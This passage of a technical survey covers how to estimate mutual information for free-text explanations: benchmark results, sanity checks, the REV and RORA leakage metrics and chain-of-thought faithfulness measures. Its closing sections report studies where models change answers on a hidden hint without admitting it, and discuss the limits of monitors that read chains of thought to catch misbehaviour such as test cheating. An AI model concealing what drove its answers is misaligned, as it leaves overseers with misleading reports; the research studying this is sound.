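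Lee and Rhee also raised the number of independent factors that the two sides share from 1 to 100. Estimates became unreliable above about 4 factors for Gaussian data, 36 for images and 64 for text. They expect these limits to matter little in practice, because 36 yes-or-no factors can distinguish 69 billion classes and no classification task has nearly that many. This argument applies to class labels, but an explanation and its input share facts and wording, which can easily form more than 69 billion combinations.

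The gap between Gaussian data and text probably arises because each factor is easier to detect in text. A review's label is either positive or negative, and it is easy to recover from the fine-tuned vector. A correlated Gaussian number gives only partial information about its counterpart. This fits the finding by Abdelaleem and colleagues that the same MI is much harder to detect when it is spread over more hidden quantities.

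### Results from 2025 and 2026

In October 2025, Ryu and colleagues ran InfoNCE-anchor on the same suite, again with batches of 64 for text and with true values from 2 to 10 bits. Over 20 runs, it followed the true MI more closely than its competitors on Gaussian data, digits and reviews. The special case with one candidate did about as well on Gaussian data but worse on digits and reviews, so the extra candidates seem to help. The listed competitors include NWJ and InfoNCE but not MINE or SMILE, so the experiment doesn't show whether the anchor beats the methods that had done best on text.

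The reviews are also a particularly easy test of the anchor, which is meant to fix the scale of the critic's scores. At 10 bits, the critic has only one nonzero ratio to learn, 1,024. Explanations whose PMI ranges from 0 to 15 nats would be a much harder test.

Also in October 2025, Chen and colleagues published tests on Llama 3 and BERT embeddings of IMDB reviews. They drew the two labels of each pair from a joint distribution they chose, which includes the binary channel as a special case, and then drew a review for each label. They used only 4,000 pairs, closer to the size of a typical set of explanations, and compressed each embedding to 16 numbers. In the table, "Gaussian flow" is the simpler flow method, which allows only Gaussian dependence.

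| Embeddings | True MI | Vector copula | MINE | InfoNCE | Gaussian flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 2.1 | 2.01 | 1.83 | 1.64 | 0.91 |
| Llama 3 | 0.9 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| BERT | 1.5 | 1.22 | 1.42 | 1.41 | 0.73 |
| BERT | 0.2 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.11 |

The vector copula was closest on the Llama embeddings, and the critics were closest on BERT at 1.5. Chen and colleagues see no significant advantage for the vector copula over critics when the MI is this low. The Gaussian flow estimated only about half the MI, which shows how much a wrong assumption about the dependence can lower an estimate.

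These numbers are less certain than they look, for two reasons. First, two reviews that are each positive or negative can share at most 1 bit, or 0.69 nats, so true values of 1.5 and 2.1 need more labels than the two described, for example from several reviews joined together. Second, the compression may have removed some information. To check, Chen and colleagues rebuilt the original vectors and found an error of 0.05 percent for BERT, but that error is relative to the vector's whole squared length. If all the vectors share a large component, the error stays small even when the differences between reviews are lost.

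In July 2026, Foresti and colleagues published the broadest comparison, which found no universal winner. It tested images but no text. With same-class sampling on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the critics failed on raw pixels. On embeddings of 16 numbers from a trained image network, MINE, NWJ and InfoNCE were within 0.03 nats of the truth for values up to 2.3 nats. With 512 numbers, they were within 0.05 nats. On raw images of digits, MINE was off by 0.40 nats and NWJ by 1.36 nats at a true value of 2.3. They conclude that compressing the data first is worthwhile, even for neural estimators that could in principle learn to do so themselves.

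One study argues that same-class sampling turns MI estimation into classification, because an estimator that can sort the items into classes has captured all the MI. To avoid this, the study extends the method to continuous factors, choosing two brightness levels with a known MI and scaling a pair of digit images to match. When the true MI was 5 nats, MINE was off by 2.30 nats, NWJ by 3.49 and MINDE by 0.93. Text length could play the same role as brightness, but none of these studies has tried it.

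### How far reviews are from explanations

The review tests are the best available evidence that neural estimators work on text at all. An estimator that fails them should not be used on explanations, but passing them is a much weaker reason to use one, because the tests are easier than the real task in at least four ways.

The shared information was easy to extract from the embeddings, because Lee and Rhee had fine-tuned BERT to represent the one property that the two reviews share. Someone scoring explanations usually uses an embedding model without fine-tuning it, and the shared facts may be hard to extract from its vectors. Lee and Rhee saw the effect of this in an image network. Their MI estimates rose from the lower layers to the top, although the data processing inequality rules out any real increase. The lower layers contained the information, but the estimators could not detect it.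 Fine-tuned embeddings correspond to the top layer, where the information was easier to extract.

The tests reached high MI by joining unrelated reviews. Each factor in the joined vectors is an independent yes-or-no property with its own fixed block of 768 numbers. The overlap between an explanation and its input is much less orderly. An explanation may name the guitar, leave out the stage, call the man a musician and add that sleeping people don't play instruments, and a single vector has to represent all of this without a separate block for each fact.

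Any two reviews with matching labels form a true pair, so 50,000 reviews can supply an almost unlimited number of fresh pairs. Each training stage used 256,000 pairs, in 4,000 steps of 64. A dataset of explanations has only one or a few explanations per input, and the tester can't recombine them into new true pairs. Foresti and colleagues used 50,000 fixed pairs in their tests on raw digits, which may be one reason their errors were larger than Lee and Rhee's on similar images.

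Finally, the PMI hardly varied between pairs, and at 10 bits it was the same for all of them. The tests therefore don't show how well mutual information can be estimated for a collection in which a few specific explanations carry most of the information and the rest are stock phrases.

### A closer test

A better benchmark would control how many facts an explanation shares with its input. *Multimodal Datasets with Controllable Mutual Information* (2025) set a precedent with images, which it generates from a causal model of hidden variables. The true mutual information in its ten datasets of 10,000 image pairs ranges from 0.03 to 1.39, and the estimates from every method tested rose with the true values.

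For text, one could proceed as follows:

1. Define eight facts, such as a person, an action, a place and an object, each with 20 equally likely values.
2. Write an input that states all eight, using one of many templates.
3. Write an explanation that states k of the eight, chosen at random, using a template chosen independently of the input.
4. Embed both texts with the model intended for the real explanations, and use the same number of pairs as in the real dataset, with each input appearing once.

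Any reader with the list of templates can recover the facts without error, so the argument for same-class sampling applies here too. The choice of facts and templates is independent of the input, and the true relevance is k ln 20, or 12.0 nats with four shared facts. There are 25.6 billion possible inputs, so repeats are not a concern.

Each setting of this design tests a different weakness. If the explanation replaces each stated fact with a wrong one 10 percent of the time, the true value drops from 12.0 to 9.5 nats. Replacing the four facts with 17 yes-or-no facts gives almost the same total, 11.8 nats, but each fact carries less of it. If k varies from one explanation to the next, independently of the input, each pair has a known PMI of k ln 20, so the tester can check scores for single explanations as well as the average. Human word associations also give PMI for single pairs, but those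 pairs are far shorter than explanations.

Informativeness needs a separate test setting because its values are much smaller. The explanation could include a phrase that points to one of three equally common labels. If the phrase points to the right label in 45 percent of cases and to each wrong one in 27.5 percent, the explanation carries 0.03 nats of information about the label. An estimator that can't distinguish this from zero at the real sample size is unsuitable for comparing explanations whose informativeness differs by so little.

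Templates are still stiffer than real explanations. A language model could rewrite each explanation in freer language, provided that it sees only the explanation and not the input. By the data processing inequality, the rewriting can't raise the MI, so k ln 20 remains an upper bound. A second model can then extract the facts from the rewritten text, and its error rate gives a lower bound. If it gets 2 percent of the facts wrong, with the errors spread evenly and independently, the true value for four facts lies between 11.4 and 12.0 nats, so an estimator that returns 6 is wrong.

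## Checks when the true value is unknown

Nobody knows the true MI for real explanations, but some changes to the data alter it in a known way. One can make such a change, rerun the whole estimation and check whether the estimate changes as expected.

### Shuffled pairs

One check is to shuffle the explanations so that each goes with a random input, retrain the critic from scratch, and evaluate it on held-out shuffled pairs. Shuffling makes the true MI zero, so the estimates from several shuffles should scatter around zero. A clearly positive average means that evaluation pairs leaked into training or that the estimator is biased upwards. With V-information, a badly trained null predictor also produces a positive average. In the image benchmark by Foresti and colleagues, one version of MINDE returned about 4 nats for independent pairs of 16-dimensional embeddings, while MINE, NWJ and InfoNCE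 were correct to two decimals.

An estimator can pass this check by always returning zero. A nearest-neighbour estimator called WKL apparently did this, since it also had no error on the independent pairs but its error equalled the true MI at every other setting.

Subtracting the shuffled estimate from the real one removes the bias only if the bias is the same for both. For example, the plug-in estimate for unique pairs is the same before and after shuffling, so the difference is 0 whatever the true mutual information is.

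A useful variant is to shuffle only among examples with the same label, which amounts to same-class sampling on one's own data. With three labels, the estimate should not exceed 1.10 nats, and should come close if the label is easy to infer from both texts.

One can also shuffle only some of the pairs. If a share ρ of the pairs stays intact and the rest are random, the true MI lies between ρI − H(ρ) and ρI, where I is the MI of the intact pairs and H(ρ) is the entropy of a yes-or-no variable with probability ρ. If I is 12 nats and half the pairs stay intact, the true MI is between 5.3 and 6 nats. Small values fall proportionally more. In the earlier table of "not" and contradictions, replacing half the pairs with random ones reduces the MI from 0.19 to 0.05 nats.

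In *Information Estimation with Discrete Diffusion*, Foresti, Franzese and Michiardi (2026) ran this test on machine-written summaries and their source texts. They used published entropy rates of English to estimate that texts as long as the summaries have an entropy of 256 to 303 nats. Their own estimator, a diffusion model that works directly on words, followed the expected line most closely. SMILE's estimates also rose roughly in a straight line but were far too low, so a straight line doesn't show that the scale is right.

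### Deleted and added text

One check is to cut every explanation to its first five words, then to its first ten, and so on, by a rule that ignores the input. By the data processing inequality, the true MI cannot rise as the text gets shorter. If the estimate rises by more than its noise, the estimator made better use of the short text than of the long one. If the estimator gives a lower bound, the higher value is also a valid lower bound for the full explanations, because they carry at least as much information as any shortened version. The length should be chosen on different held-out pairs from those used for the final estimate, because the highest of several noisy values tends to be too high.

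The opposite check adds text by appending a sentence, drawn at random from an unrelated source, to each explanation after a fixed separator. A reader could strip the sentence off, so the true MI stays the same. A lower estimate means that the embedding or the critic loses relevant content when irrelevant text follows it. A higher estimate suggests overfitting.

The check on shortened text does not apply to V-information, because Xu and colleagues defined it so that processing can increase it.

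A classifier's guess at the label is also computed from the explanation, so its accuracy sets a minimum for informativeness. If a classifier labels 80 percent of held-out explanations correctly and the three labels are equally common, the informativeness is at least 0.46 nats by Fano's inequality, and an estimate of 0.2 nats would be too low. Foresti, Franzese and Michiardi similarly used a classifier's accuracy to get a reference value for DNA sequences labelled as human or worm.

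### Two independent copies

One check groups the pairs at random into twos, joins the vectors of the two inputs end to end, does the same with the two explanations, and estimates the MI of the joined pairs. The result should be twice the MI of single pairs. Grouping halves the number of examples, so the single-pair estimate should use a random half of the original pairs.

A ratio close to 1 usually points to a ceiling. If InfoNCE with 64 candidates gives 3.5 nats for single pairs, it can give at most 4.16 nats for joined pairs, so the ratio can't exceed 1.19. If no ceiling is near, a ratio well below 2 suggests that the critic or the sample is too small to estimate that much shared information. Joining the texts before embedding them also tests the embedding model.

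### How estimators have done on these tests

Song and Ermon proposed the tests in 2019 and tried them on small images. One variable was an image and the other was its top rows, so the estimate should start at zero and grow with the number of rows. For data processing, they added a second copy of the image to the first variable and a slightly smaller set of its top rows to the second, which should not change the estimate. For additivity, they used two different images. No estimator passed all the tests.

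Later work repeated the tests with newer methods. *Deep Learning Models for Physical Layer Communications* (2025) used InfoNCE, SMILE and f-DIME, a newer family of critic-based estimators. *MMG* (2025) introduced an estimator based on diffusion models. In *MIST* (2025), Gritsai, Richards and colleagues trained a network on 625,000 artificial datasets to predict the MI directly from a sample.

| Tests by | Estimator | Independence | Data processing | Additivity |
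|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and Ermon | InfoNCE, SMILE | Pass | Pass | Fail, except at low MI |
| Song and Ermon | MINE | Pass | Fail on digits | Fail, except at low MI |
| Song and Ermon | Generative models of each variable | Fail | Fail on photographs | Nearly perfect |
| *Deep Learning Models for Physical Layer Communications* | InfoNCE, SMILE, f-DIME | Nearly all pass | Nearly all pass | All fail |
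| *MMG* | MMG | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Gritsai and colleagues | MIST | Roughly pass | Fail | Fail |

*A Neural Difference-of-Entropies Estimator for Mutual Information* (2025) also found that most methods return zero for independent images. Estimators still fail the additivity check, where Song and Ermon saw the ratio fall to 1 as the MI grew.

Lee and Rhee object that judging estimators by these tests "can be highly misleading", because the true MI remains unknown. Song and Ermon themselves call the conditions necessary but not sufficient. An estimator that always returned half the true MI would pass all three. An estimator can also fail tests despite being more accurate than another on artificial data. MIST's squared error on such data was about a tenth of KSG's for families of distributions used in its training, and a fifth for new ones, but it fails two of the tests.

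An estimator's design can also make a test uninformative. In *Mutual Information Estimation via Normalizing Flows*, Butakov, Tolmachev and colleagues (2024) describe this problem in their own method, which first uses a normalizing flow to transform the data to a normal distribution. Checking that the estimate stays the same after a reversible re-coding of the data then measures only how well the flow undoes the re-coding. The method could still be biased towards data that are easy to make normal, and neither this check nor the independence test would reveal the bias.

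### Varying the number of candidates

One check for InfoNCE is to evaluate the trained critic with different numbers of candidates, K, such as 64, 256 and 1,024. If K is large enough, the estimate levels off. If the estimate rises by about 0.69 nats each time K doubles, it is rising only because ln K is. The table gives the expected estimates from a perfect critic when all inputs are equally likely and each has its own explanation.

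| K | Ceiling (nats) | Estimate if the true MI is 5 | Estimate if the true MI is 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 4.16 | 3.89 | 4.16 |
| 256 | 5.55 | 4.67 | 5.54 |
| 1,024 | 6.93 | 4.92 | 6.93 |

At K = 64, the two cases look almost the same, and only the larger batches separate them.

Even a slow rise in the estimate as K grows can mean that some explanations are at the ceiling. In the earlier example where one explanation in ten is highly specific and the rest are a stock phrase, the estimate at K = 64 is far below the ceiling. But it still grows by 0.07 nats each time K doubles, because the ceiling rises by 0.69 nats and a tenth of the explanations rise with it.

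### Varying the sample size and extrapolating

A mutual information estimate that still changes as the data grow is not final. Abdelaleem and colleagues built a protocol around this idea, and it can end without reporting an estimate.

1. **Stop early.** After every pass through the training data, compute the estimate on the training pairs and on held-out pairs. Find the pass where the held-out estimate peaks, and record the training estimate from that pass.
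2. **Look for a low-dimensional shared structure.** Use a separable critic. Start with output vectors of one number and lengthen them until the estimate stops rising. A plateau suggests that a limited number of hidden quantities carries the dependence.
3. **Split the data.** Divide the pairs into γ equal parts that do not overlap, for γ from 1 to 10, and estimate the MI on each part.
4. **Check for a straight line.** Plot the average estimate against γ and fit a curve with a linear and a quadratic term. If the quadratic coefficient is more than a tenth of the linear one, drop the largest γ and fit again. If this leaves only values up to γ = 5, report that the estimation is unreliable.
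5. **Extrapolate.** Otherwise, extend the straight line to γ = 0, which corresponds to unlimited data.

For example, averages of 3.0 nats on the full data, 2.8 on halves and 2.6 on thirds would extrapolate to 3.2. With InfoNCE, K should be the same for every part, or the smaller parts will also have a lower ceiling.

The first step is the most debatable. Held-out estimates tend to be too low because the critic has not fitted those pairs, and Abdelaleem and colleagues found in their tests that the training value at the peak was closer to the truth. But they justify the rule only for critics that are already close to the best possible one, and using the training value gives up the guarantee of a lower bound, which holds only for held-out pairs. Running the same procedure on shuffled explanations is a simple safeguard, since the recorded training value should then be near zero.

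Their example with real images pairs a rotated and rescaled handwritten digit with a different image of the same digit on a noisy background. The two images share only the digit's identity, so the true MI is log₂ 10, about 3.3 bits. With 16,384 pairs of 784-pixel images, the estimate levelled off once the vectors had 32 numbers, and the extrapolation gave 3.13 ± 0.12 bits. The true value is within two error bars of this estimate, and may be slightly below 3.3 bits if the noise hides some digits completely. A kink in the line at γ = 4 indicated that about 4,000 pairs or fewer would give an estimate that is too low.

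A wrong estimate can still pass the protocol. On one artificial task with a true MI of 1.02 nats, a small critic passed the straight-line check with an estimate of 0.69 ± 0.04 nats, while a larger critic gave 0.99 ± 0.05. An f-DIME estimator passed the same check on 256 pairs and extrapolated to 1.14 bits when the true value was 4 bits. There, the fitted line ran above all the points at large γ, so Abdelaleem and colleagues recommend also inspecting the residuals.

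Abdelaleem and colleagues have tested the protocol on artificial vectors and images but not on text. People working with text will often freeze an embedding model, and the estimate can then be stable even if the model has discarded relevant detail. With a frozen image network, estimates for photographs in 100 classes settled quickly at about 4 bits, although the mutual information would be 6.6 bits if the classes were perfectly distinct. They attribute the gap to similar classes, but lost detail would produce the same stable estimate. More data would not reveal the loss, but repeating the sweep with a second embedding model may.

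### Error bars

Retraining the critic with different random seeds shows how much the estimate depends on the critic's initial weights and the batch order. Abdelaleem and colleagues found that the spread of neural estimates hardly changed with sample size, probably because most of it comes from randomness in training. The estimate from a single run can therefore look much more certain than it is.

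Repeating the estimate with different splits into training and held-out pairs shows how much it depends on which pairs the critic was trained on. Pairs that share a premise should stay on the same side of the split, because otherwise the critic may recognise a text it saw in training.

The standard error of the single-pair scores measures the additional uncertainty from the choice of held-out examples. To compare two explainers on the same inputs, one should first subtract one explainer's score from the other's on each input, because some inputs raise or lower both scores.

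Bootstrapping draws new samples from the data with replacement, so each sample contains only about 63 percent of the original pairs, some of them several times. If copies of one pair land in both the training and held-out sets, the critic is scored on a pair it has memorised. Resampling only the held-out scores, with the critic frozen, avoids this.

None of these error bars accounts for bias, because every run shares the same embedding, critic design and ceiling. Gritsai and colleagues computed 95 percent bootstrap intervals on data with known MI. MIST's intervals contained the true value about 80 percent of the time, and KSG's only about half as often, mainly because KSG's estimates were too low in all but the lowest dimensions. More data can increase the error even as the error bar shrinks. When Abdelaleem and colleagues applied their protocol to data with a true MI of 4 bits, the estimate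 was 4.1 ± 0.2 bits with 256 pairs and 3.7 ± 0.1 bits with 16,384 pairs.

### What to report

A report of an MI score should state:

- the quantity, its unit and, for V-information, the direction and the predictive family
- the number of pairs and of distinct inputs, how they were divided, and whether the explainer saw the label
- the embedding model, critic, estimator, number and source of wrong candidates, and stopping rule
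- whether the value comes from training or held-out pairs, and whether it is a bound
- the ceiling, such as ln K or the entropy of the labels
- the estimates for shuffled, shortened and joined pairs
- the estimates at several values of K and several sample sizes, and whether extrapolation succeeded
- what varied between the runs behind the error bar
- the error of the same procedure on text with known MI, at the same sample size

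## Measuring what a free-text explanation adds about the answer

Informativeness and conditional MI are both highest when every explanation just states the correct answer, as in "The answer is B because it is B". This is called label leakage, where an explanation reveals the answer by stating or hinting at it without giving a reason.

Not every score corrects for explanations that state the answer. *Chart-RVR* (2025), which trains models to answer questions about charts, scores their reasoning by how much it raises another model's log-probability for the correct answer, given the chart. Reasoning that only stated the correct answer would score close to the maximum.

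Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, measured how large the effect can be on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions such as whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. They trained one model to answer from the question alone and others from the question plus an explanation. Relevant facts collected by people raised the log-probability of the correct answer by 0.121 nats on average. The sentence "The answer is True" (or "False") raised it by 0.673 nats, close to the maximum of 0.69 nats for two equally common answers.

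Older metrics that compare accuracy have the same weakness. Leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) is meant to correct for it by splitting explanations into two groups, according to whether a model can guess the label from the explanation alone. It computes the gain in accuracy for each group and averages the two. If every explanation leaks the label, one group is empty and LAS is undefined, as happened with the bare statements.

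### REV: comparison with a vacuous explanation

Chen and colleagues designed REV to give no credit for restating the answer. It compares each explanation with a vacuous one that only combines the input and the answer.

1. Turn the input and the answer into one statement. For example, "Where can personal mushrooms be kept fresh?" and "refrigerator" become "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." For sentence pairs, fill in a template such as "premise contradicts hypothesis" and paraphrase the result, so that the evaluators can't learn the template.
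2. Train an evaluator, here the language model T5 Large, to produce the correct answer from the vacuous statement.
3. Train another evaluator to produce it from the vacuous statement and a human-written explanation together.
4. For each explanation to be scored, subtract the log-probability of the answer without the explanation from the log-probability with it.

The average is the conditional V-information of the explanation about the answer, given the vacuous statement.

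In one example, the question is how a dog is likely to communicate with another dog, and the answer is "bark". The human explanation defines a bark as a sharp cry and adds that dogs communicate this way. It scored 2.11, so it made the answer e^2.11, or about 8.2, times as probable. Since no probability exceeds 1, the evaluator that saw only the vacuous statement must have assigned "bark" a probability of 12 percent or less. The irrelevant sentence "Bark is covering", taken from a knowledge base, scored −4.37, making the answer 79 times less probable.

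Chen and colleagues applied REV to four datasets, including ECQA, CoS-E and QuaRTz. ECQA and CoS-E both contain explanations for commonsense questions with five choices, but the CoS-E explanations are known to be worse. QuaRTz contains questions about how one quantity affects another. The machine-generated explanations came from T5 Large.

| Dataset | Human explanation | Model explains the correct answer | Model answers, then explains | Model explains, then answers |
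|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA | 0.794 | 0.781 | 0.584 | 0.560 |
| CoS-E | 0.242 | 0.405 | 0.231 | 0.120 |
| QuaRTz | 1.392 | 1.370 | 1.345 | 1.017 |
| e-SNLI | 0.075 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.005 |

Crowdworkers rated all four kinds of explanation for 230 ECQA questions, and their ratings were compared with REV. Three workers per explanation judged whether it justified the answer and, if so, how much it added beyond the question and answer. The average ratings put the four kinds in the same order as REV, while LAS and a similar metric without a leakage correction swapped the last two. This agreement is encouraging, but it rests on only four averages. On 250 explanations written by GPT-3, a positive REV score agreed in 80 percent of cases with people's judgement of whether the explanation supported the answer.

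REV does not measure whether the answer is right. GPT-3 answered 77 percent of commonsense questions correctly and LaMDA 59 percent, but LaMDA's chains of thought had a higher average REV score (0.99, compared with 0.92 for GPT-3). Chains of thought that led to wrong answers scored about as high as those that led to right ones.

### What a REV score depends on

A reader who had the question could read the answer off the vacuous statement, so no explanation could add information about the answer. A positive REV score is possible only because the evaluator is not given the question or the choices, or because it interprets the statement imperfectly. In the mushroom example, it has to identify "refrigerator", not "personal mushrooms", as the answer. An explanation may therefore score well partly because it shows which words are the answer.

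An explanation can get a high REV score even if it does little more than repeat the question and the answer. One model-written explanation scored 1.36, well above the average for human explanations, with little more than the statement that doing housework all day is likely to make you tired. Jiang and colleagues found that repeating the question alone scored 0.436, more than any explanation in their other tests of REV. But naming the answer is not enough for a high score. In Jiang and colleagues' ECQA test, a bare statement of the answer scored −0.010, while the human explanations scored 0.284. Chen and colleagues also tested knowledge-base sentences that contained the answer but didn't explain it. These averaged 0.26, compared with 1.14 for human explanations of the same questions.

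The vacuous statement also limits the scale, because REV can't exceed the average loss of the evaluator that sees only this statement. Chen and colleagues attribute the tiny e-SNLI scores to poor explanations, many of which follow a template such as "A implies B". That may be right, but the baseline offers another reason. Their example of a vacuous statement for e-SNLI is "A dog running in the surf indicates a dog is at the beach." The word "indicates" reveals the label, and there are only three labels, so even an excellent explanation could add little. REV scores from different datasets are therefore not comparable, and it makes sense to report the baseline loss next to the score.

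### RORA: training the evaluator to ignore the leak

RORA drops the vacuous statement and gives the evaluator the question. It then tries to stop the evaluator from using the words that leak the label.

1. **Find the leaking words.** Train a small, simple model to predict the label from the explanation alone. Measure how much each word contributes to its predictions, average this over the dataset, and flag the words above a threshold. A small model is useful here because it can't follow the reasoning and has to rely on shortcuts.
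2. **Rewrite them.** Mask the flagged words and have a language model fill the gaps once for each possible label. "The answer is True" then also appears as "The answer is False", while words that don't depend on the label mostly stay the same. The correct label attached to the example does not change.
3. **Train the evaluator on all versions.** Add a penalty that grows when making the predictions more or less confident would lower the loss on one of the versions. An evaluator that trusted "The answer is True" would be right in one version and wrong in another, so it would incur this penalty.
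4. **Score the original explanations.** Subtract the log-probability that a model gives the correct label from the question alone.

Jiang and colleagues found in pilot tests that simply masking the leaking words leaves gaps that models can exploit. In "He XXX ride a horse", the form of the verb shows that an auxiliary is missing, which makes a negation more likely. Zaninello, Dessì and colleagues (2025) still used masking in *Explanations explained*, replacing label words with XXX and testing how well three language models labelled e-SNLI pairs. Average accuracy was 0.50 without explanations, 0.61 with human explanations and 0.95 with explanations from a DeepSeek model that had seen the correct label. Some of that gain could come from leakage that the masking missed.

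The table shows results for StrategyQA in nats. "Uncorrected" is the conditional V-information given the question, without RORA's changes. People rated the machine explanations from −1 (does not support the answer) to 3 (adds sufficient information).

| Explanation | Uncorrected | REV | RORA | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-collected facts | 0.121 | −0.038 | 0.115 | – |
| The same facts plus the answer | 0.673 | 0.145 | 0.119 | – |
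| Vacuous statement | 0.505 | −0.005 | 0.043 | – |
| The answer only | 0.673 | 0.147 | 0.038 | – |
| GPT-4 | 0.501 | −0.066 | 0.283 | 2.69 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.412 | −0.083 | 0.253 | 2.32 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.155 | −0.035 | 0.100 | 1.16 |
| Flan-T5 Large | 0.102 | −0.013 | 0.061 | 0.39 |

REV fails here because the vacuous statement for a yes-or-no question already reveals the answer, as "Chuck Norris could ride a horse" reveals a yes. The baseline evaluator therefore has little uncertainty left, and only explanations that state the answer outright reduce it. REV gave those explanations the highest scores and ranked the four language models in almost the reverse of the human order.

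RORA gave similar scores to the facts with and without the answer attached, and much lower scores to the explanations that only restated things. The uncorrected score also ranked the four models in the same order as human raters did, so the correction isn't always needed for a ranking. But the correction lowered GPT-4's score by almost half, and one of GPT-4's published explanations does end with "The answer: yes." For individual explanations, the correlation with human ratings was 0.36 for RORA and 0.05 for REV. Even RORA's correlation is too weak to justify judging a single explanation by its score.

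RORA still gives some credit for restating. On ECQA, vacuous statements scored 0.325, a quarter of the 1.30 that human explanations received. Scores also depend on the evaluator. Replacing T5 with DeBERTa, another language model, raised the score of the StrategyQA facts from 0.115 to 0.381. A very strong penalty pushes every score towards zero, because the evaluator then ignores almost everything. Testing on explanations with an artificial leak, like those in the table, is a good way to choose the settings.

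A word can leak the label and also be part of the reason, which is a harder problem. "Sleeping people can't play instruments" explains a contradiction, but "can't" may be common in explanations of contradictions and rare elsewhere. RORA would then flag "can't" and create a version saying that sleeping people can play instruments. The evaluator would learn to ignore the difference between the two versions, although the explanation depends on it. RORA can therefore score good explanations too low, especially in datasets like e-SNLI where a few words are strongly associated with each label.

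### Three properties of a chain of thought

A chain of thought comes before the answer, so it is no fault if the chain settles the answer. The concern is that the model may have reached the answer in some other way. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, describe a faithful chain as one through which the relevant information passes on its way from the prompt P to the answer A. With C for the chain, they require three properties:

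- **Sufficiency:** H(A|C) is low, so the chain largely determines the answer.
- **Completeness:** I(P;A|C) is close to zero, so the prompt adds almost nothing about the answer once the chain is known.
- **Necessity:** changing the chain changes the answer.

Suppose a prompt contains a hint that the answer is B. The model switches its answer to B, but its chain of thought stays almost the same and never mentions the hint. Someone who read only the chain of thought would not expect B, while someone who also read the prompt would, so the chain of thought is incomplete as an explanation.

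Perfect sufficiency implies completeness, although Jia and colleagues call the three properties logically independent. I(P;A|C) equals H(A|C) − H(A|P,C), so it can't exceed H(A|C). *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) describes a model that answered E without a hint. When given a hint towards B, it wrote a coherent derivation of B and didn't mention the hint. That chain determines the answer, so it can be both sufficient and complete while omitting what changed the model's answer.

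Jia and colleagues estimate the three properties using KL measures and gradient measures. The KL measures compare the model's normal answer probabilities with those it gives when its answer can't attend to part of the text. The gradient measures are based on how strongly a small change in each token's vector affects the loss on the answer.

| Property | Measure | What it computes | Value for a faithful chain |
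|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Answer entropy | Uncertainty of a separate model that reads only the chain | Low |
| Completeness | KL-DE | Shift in the answer probabilities when the prompt is blocked | Low |
| Completeness | Grad-DE | Prompt's share of the total gradient | Low |
| Necessity | KL-Nec | Shift in the answer probabilities when the chain is blocked | High |
| Necessity | Grad-Nec | Chain's share of the total gradient | High |

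To validate the measures, they added hints to GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and kept the cases in which the hint changed the model's answer. Four language models judged whether each chain of thought acknowledged the hint's influence, and rated 89.4 percent of chains faithful for Qwen3-8B and 54.3 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B. Qwen3-8B also scored as more faithful on the entropy and gradient measures. On KL-Nec, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B scored as significantly more faithful, contrary to the judges' ratings.

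The failure of KL-Nec is informative, but the success of the other measures is weaker evidence than it seems, because with only two models, a measure unrelated to faithfulness has an even chance of ordering them correctly. The significance tests show that the models differ on each measure, but their size or writing style could also explain the differences. Chain length is one possible cause, because the gradient shares add up over tokens. If every token mattered equally, a chain of 1,000 tokens after a prompt of 200 would have a Grad-Nec of about 83 percent, and a chain of 2,000 tokens about 91 percent. A better test would take chains of similar length from one model and check whether the measures separate those that acknowledge the hint from those that don't.

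### Why KL measures mislead when answers are nearly certain

If the model is almost sure of its answer, the KL divergence is roughly −ln m, where m is the probability the model assigns to the same answer when part of the text is blocked. The divergence then depends mostly on how confident the model is under unusual conditions.

If m is 0.01, the divergence is 4.6 nats, and if it is 0.0001, the divergence is 9.2. In both cases the model no longer favors its original answer, so the doubling reflects greater confidence in something else rather than greater reliance on the blocked text. Jia and colleagues saw a related problem in a model trained to repair code. KL-DE varied strongly with the entropy of the answer, but in no consistent direction, while Grad-DE changed much more smoothly. Grad-DE was probably smoother because near-certainty shrinks the gradients for all tokens by a similar factor,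 which cancels when one computes shares.

KL-Nec can also be too low. If the model gives the same answer with 98 percent probability when the chain is blocked, KL-Nec is only about 0.02 nats. This shows only that the model could have answered without the chain, and it may still have used it. A capable model that works through its chain may score lower than a weak model that can't answer without one.

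Angdembay and colleagues found the same reversal in a test that removes one step at a time and measures how much the probability of the answer changes. On 633 chains with human labels, a chain labelled faithful scored higher than one labelled unfaithful only 35 percent of the time, when chance would give 50. Among chains with correct answers, faithful ones averaged 0.230 and rationalisations 0.405. The researchers suggest that a model that really solved the problem can work out the missing step again, while an answer tied closely to a rationalisation changes when a step is removed. The human labels could be wrong about what the model did, but the reversal also appeared in chains where the researchers had used hints to establish what the answer depended on.

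### What a reader can learn and what the model used

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) separates three qualities of an explanation: whether people find it understandable (plausibility), whether it helps them reach a goal (utility), and whether it reflects the model's computation (faithfulness). REV and RORA come closest to measuring utility, with a trained model as the reader. Neither provides evidence of faithfulness.

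Suppose two models both write out a sum step by step and then state the total. One reads the total off its last step. The other works it out internally before writing and does not use the steps. If the two always produce the same texts, they have the same REV and RORA scores, H(A|C) and I(P;A|C), because these depend only on the texts. But if someone changes a digit in the last step before each model answers, only the model that reads its steps will give a different total.

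*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* reaches a similar conclusion about monitors, the people or models that read chains of thought to catch misbehaviour. For monitoring to work, the chain must carry information about the output beyond what the prompt provides, but this is not sufficient, because a chain that rationalises the output or copies part of it also meets this condition. A chain can also carry a lot of information about the output but none about the property of interest, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. If the chain adds I nats of information about that property, reading it can raise an ideal monitor's accuracy by at most √(2I), which is 20 percentage points when I is 0.02.

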